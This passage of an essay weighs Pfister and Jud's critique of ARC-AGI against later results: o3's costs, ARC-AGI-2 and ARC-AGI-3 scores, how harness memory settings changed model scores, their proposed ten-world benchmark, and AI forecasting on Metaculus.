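Results on newly made puzzles are also mixed. Mondorf and colleagues generated 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test inputs, and tried eight open reasoning models on them. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test input in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A solver that found the right rule and applied it reliably would have solved all ten.

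The team also found that tasks with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar patterns of activity inside the model, even when the grids looked quite different. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign of abstraction. Pfister and Jud could call it a stored library of operations, and both descriptions may be right. The team hasn't shown that the model relies on these patterns to solve the tasks.

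### The cost of a high score

Pfister and Jud include efficiency in their definition of intelligence, and they object that o3 was not very efficient. They put the cost of the larger run at about $346,000, or $3,460 per task. ARC Prize later raised the per-task figure to $4,560, but only because it applied a higher price per token. Having people solve the tasks had cost ARC Prize roughly $5 per task.

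Comparable scores on ARC-AGI-1 have since become much cheaper:

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 |

In December 2025, ARC Prize, as quoted by Willison, described GPT-5.2 Pro's result as a roughly 390-fold improvement in efficiency within a year. Vahdati and colleagues, who list the other two newer systems, attribute the saving mainly to fewer attempts per task. Fewer attempts can't be the whole explanation. Going from 1,024 attempts to six made o3-preview about 170 times cheaper, but it also lowered the score by 12 points. GPT-5.2 Pro beat the score of the larger run for less than half the price of the smaller one. Gemini 3 Flash came within three points of o3-preview's best score and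 cost 17 cents per task, about a twenty-fifth of the price of a single o3-preview attempt.

Prices are a rough measure of computing, since they also depend on hardware and on what companies choose to charge. Still, 17 cents buys too little computing for massive trialling. The complaint about computing power applies mainly to o3-preview's larger run, but the complaint about knowledge may have become more serious since then, because newer models have probably seen many more ARC puzzles in training.

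## The proposed benchmark and later tests in unknown environments

Pfister and Jud also make a wider argument that doesn't depend on how o3 worked. They argue that most problems, in the physical world and in many other domains, allow only one or a few attempts, as in the coffee machine and car examples. They conclude that massive trialling cannot be a basis for AGI.

A robot can practise grasping a cup in simulation thousands of times before it touches a real one. Pfister and Jud accept this, but only where someone already knows enough about the room, the cup and the hand to simulate everything relevant. In that case, the conditions are known, and the robot is acquiring a skill. They add that some situations are too complex to simulate, would take too much computing power, or require action before a simulation could finish.

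This argument is persuasive about a machine that can only guess and check. But Pfister and Jud support the word "most" only with examples, and whether one gets another attempt often depends on how much harm a mistake does. A spoiled coffee costs a few francs, and learner drivers make plenty of mistakes at low speed beside an instructor. A system that searches by trial and error where mistakes are harmless also needn't do so where they are serious, just as people who solve sudokus partly by trial and error don't cross roads that way.

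The point about simulation also doesn't account for an agent that builds its own model of an unknown world. The agent could explore carefully, model what it sees, and do its trial and error inside the model. It wouldn't know the conditions at the start, but it would later know them well enough to simulate them. Pfister's longer paper similarly describes intelligence as predicting the effect of an action without performing it.

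### Ten unknown worlds

Pfister and Jud's proposed benchmark applies their definition of intelligence directly. Their example has ten worlds that nobody knows anything about in advance.

In one world, the agent controls a robot in a simulation of Mars. It has to work out what its body can do and how Mars behaves, and then build accommodation for astronauts. In another, it has an alien body on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe and must produce a particular chemical element. A third world is a digital strategy game against human players, whose moves the agent has to anticipate. In a fourth, the agent cannot act, but sees past states and has to predict future ones, such as how a habitat will develop or how well a new product will sell.

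Each agent faces a given world only once, because it could rely on memory the second time. An agent's score depends on how quickly and how completely it achieves the goals. Pfister and Jud suggest that testers could also consider training time and require systems to be compact, which would make it harder to prepare for every kind of world. Testers could begin with simpler worlds, since the paper's examples need at least human-level intelligence. Pfister and Jud leave many details open but suggest a modified version of Genesis, a physics simulator for robotics, as a possible starting point.

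Some of the examples fit the principle badly. A language model trained on texts about Martian gravity and building methods starts with a large advantage on Mars, and the same goes for predicting sales. The gas planet is a much better test of what an agent can do without relevant knowledge. Pfister and Jud also set no limit on attempts within a world. A robot could knock down a bad shelter and start again, losing only time, so the benchmark wouldn't necessarily reproduce the condition they consider decisive.

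### Human notions or none

Pfister and Jud think that strange worlds would force programmers to concentrate on intelligence, because building in human core knowledge, or a human understanding of cause and effect, would handicap an agent in a universe where those notions don't hold. They admit that even these worlds would have something in common, since a person has to imagine them and a computer has to run them, and that a system might exploit these similarities with enough training.

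Chollet wants to keep tests within the human range, and the third version of his benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, gives this position some practical support. It consists of small video games. According to its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the games use only core knowledge, so that success depends on reasoning instead of learned facts. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed it on first contact, so a model's failure can't be explained by the game being impossible.

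If a test were set on a four-dimensional gas planet, nobody would know whether a score of 2% was terrible or excellent. Pfister and Jud could still rank machines against each other, but nobody could tell from a ranking when a machine has become AGI. Chollet's argument seems stronger when the question is whether machines have reached human-level generality. Pfister and Jud's worry carries more weight for a machine meant to explore places where human notions are misleading.

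### The same format again

Pfister and Jud thought that minor adjustments could not fix the coloured-grid puzzles, because the weakness lay in the format. ARC Prize kept that format in the first successor, ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025. It has rules that take several steps or require the solver to read a shape as a symbol. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for the original. The released o3 scored about 3%, according to the paper that introduced ARC-AGI-2.

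That lead over the machines didn't last long. Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per task. A team at the chipmaker NVIDIA built it by training a small model on artificial puzzles and then using test-time training. ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams also passed 85%. Faisal (2026) adds in *ARC Prize 2026* that all the winning programs can run offline.

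These results fit the complaint about the format fairly well. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how being able to check answers also helps developers before the test. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve puzzles, keep the solutions that a checker confirms, train the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeat, which can produce millions of practice tasks. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with leading models, intentionally or not. Faisal also mentions a network trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. It scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, though a network that small can hardly have much general intelligence.

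### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a much better test of Pfister and Jud's claim. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do, what the shapes are or what counts as winning, so it has to find out by acting. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the agent to combine what it learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though it tolerated some lucky wins on opening levels.

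The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline. ARC Prize ranks the people who finished a level by how many actions they took and uses roughly the middle one. The agent's score for the level is then:

```
(human actions ÷ agent's actions)²
```

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. ARC Prize stops the run at five times the baseline. An agent that beats the baseline gets a little extra, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15 for the first level, 2/15 for the second and so on up to 5/15. An agent that plays the first three levels at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

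Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error. In a 2025 preview contest, the two best programs explored as many actions as they could to find a winning combination, with some guidance about which to try. They scored 12.58% and 6.71% on three hidden games. When the full benchmark appeared, the leading language models scored between 0.1% (Grok 4.20) and 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). Pfister and Jud's argument looked very strong at that point, because reasoning models had become excellent at puzzles with checkable answers but failed almost completely once each attempt counted against their score.

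### Two scores for one model

Six months later, the results were quite different. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. The table gives two scores for most models because the result depends on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from Faisal.

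| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | none reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

For Fable 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gave a slightly lower figure of 79%.

The two harnesses differ in how much information a model can carry forward. ARC Prize's standard harness lets it keep only the notes it writes. OpenAI complained in July that this had held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had a record of its actions but not of the plan behind them, and had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the earliest moves once the record passed 175,000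 characters.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of two features of a provider's harness, which keeps the reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to a sixth.

With GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The article's title still goes too far, because a person who forgot the reason for every move would also play badly, and nobody would credit their good games to their memory instead of to them.

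It matters whether a harness contains hints about the games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that Duke University researchers developed on a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's two settings are general. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder, accepted settings that are available to all API users (customers who connect their own software to a model) and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if they report settings and costs clearly. The standard score is therefore fairer for comparing companies, while the provider's score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do.

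### How close the games come to the ten worlds

ARC-AGI-3 resembles Pfister and Jud's proposal in some ways and departs from it in others:

| | Pfister and Jud's proposal | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | Ten, as different as possible, some with other laws of physics | Turn-based games on a coloured grid |
| Goal | Given to the agent | Left for the agent to discover |
| Useful prior notions | Perhaps none | Human core knowledge |
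| Efficiency | Time taken, perhaps also training time | Number of actions compared with people |
| Repeats | Never the same world twice | First encounter, but some games allow undoing a move |
| Other players | Human opponents in one world | None |

ARC-AGI-3 is harder than the proposed benchmark in one respect, because its goals are hidden. It also rewards the efficiency that Pfister and Jud found lacking in o3. According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It reduced unfamiliar games to compact sets of rules and made up its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. This is close to the possibility missing from the argument about simulation, that an agent can learn the conditions by acting and then plan within its own model of them.

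A harness called Schema makes this procedure explicit. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write each game's workings as a program, compare the program's predictions with the record of play, and use the program to plan its moves. The score of about 99% is for the public games, which are easier than the private ones and which ARC Prize doesn't accept as a measure of progress. A record of past moves can serve the same purpose as the example pairs in a grid puzzle. An agent can test any number of candidate rules against it without making another move, so massive trialling is compatible with very few real attempts.

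ARC Prize doesn't penalise this, since it counts only actions in the game and not reasoning, but Pfister and Jud might want to. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 per session plus $5 for each game they solved. They got through about nine games per session, so each game cost very roughly $13 to $21.

Even so, it is hard to maintain that systems built on language models fail whenever they can't try out their answers in advance. Either Astra doesn't rely on massive trialling, or it does its trialling internally and this works in worlds that were new to it. The games are an easier version of the problem, though, because they wait while the player thinks, unlike traffic, and a wasted move usually does less harm than a car crash. Developers could also train models on artificial games of the same kind, as they can with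 puzzles. ARC Prize tried to guard against this by making the private games quite different from the public ones, but it can't rule out such training.

Astra's success doesn't show that o3 was AGI. Astra is a much later system, and even the models that scored under 1% in March 2026 were newer than o3. A successor's abilities are evidence of where this line of research could lead, but not of what o3-preview could do in December 2024.

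Constantin notes that ARC Prize does not describe even Astra as AGI. At the launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era", which Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads as a claim about history and not a measurement. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Such tasks are closer to exploration in Pfister and Jud's sense, which means framing a problem.

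### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments are a real counterpart to the world in which an agent can only predict. On the website Metaculus, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, so nobody can test an answer beforehand. In October 2026, AFP reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup the previous month, and that no AI had won it before.

Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had been 20 points in spring 2025.

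Forecasting is a stricter test than ARC-AGI-3 in one way, because a forecaster can't experiment to see how the future reacts. It is a poorer test of intelligence in Pfister and Jud's sense, because a good forecaster relies on extensive knowledge of how elections, markets and wars usually go. They could fairly say that the bots are applying stored knowledge. But they also argued that stored skills are unreliable in new conditions, and they gave the future as an example of conditions that nobody fully knows. On these questions, at least, the bots were about as reliable as the professionals.
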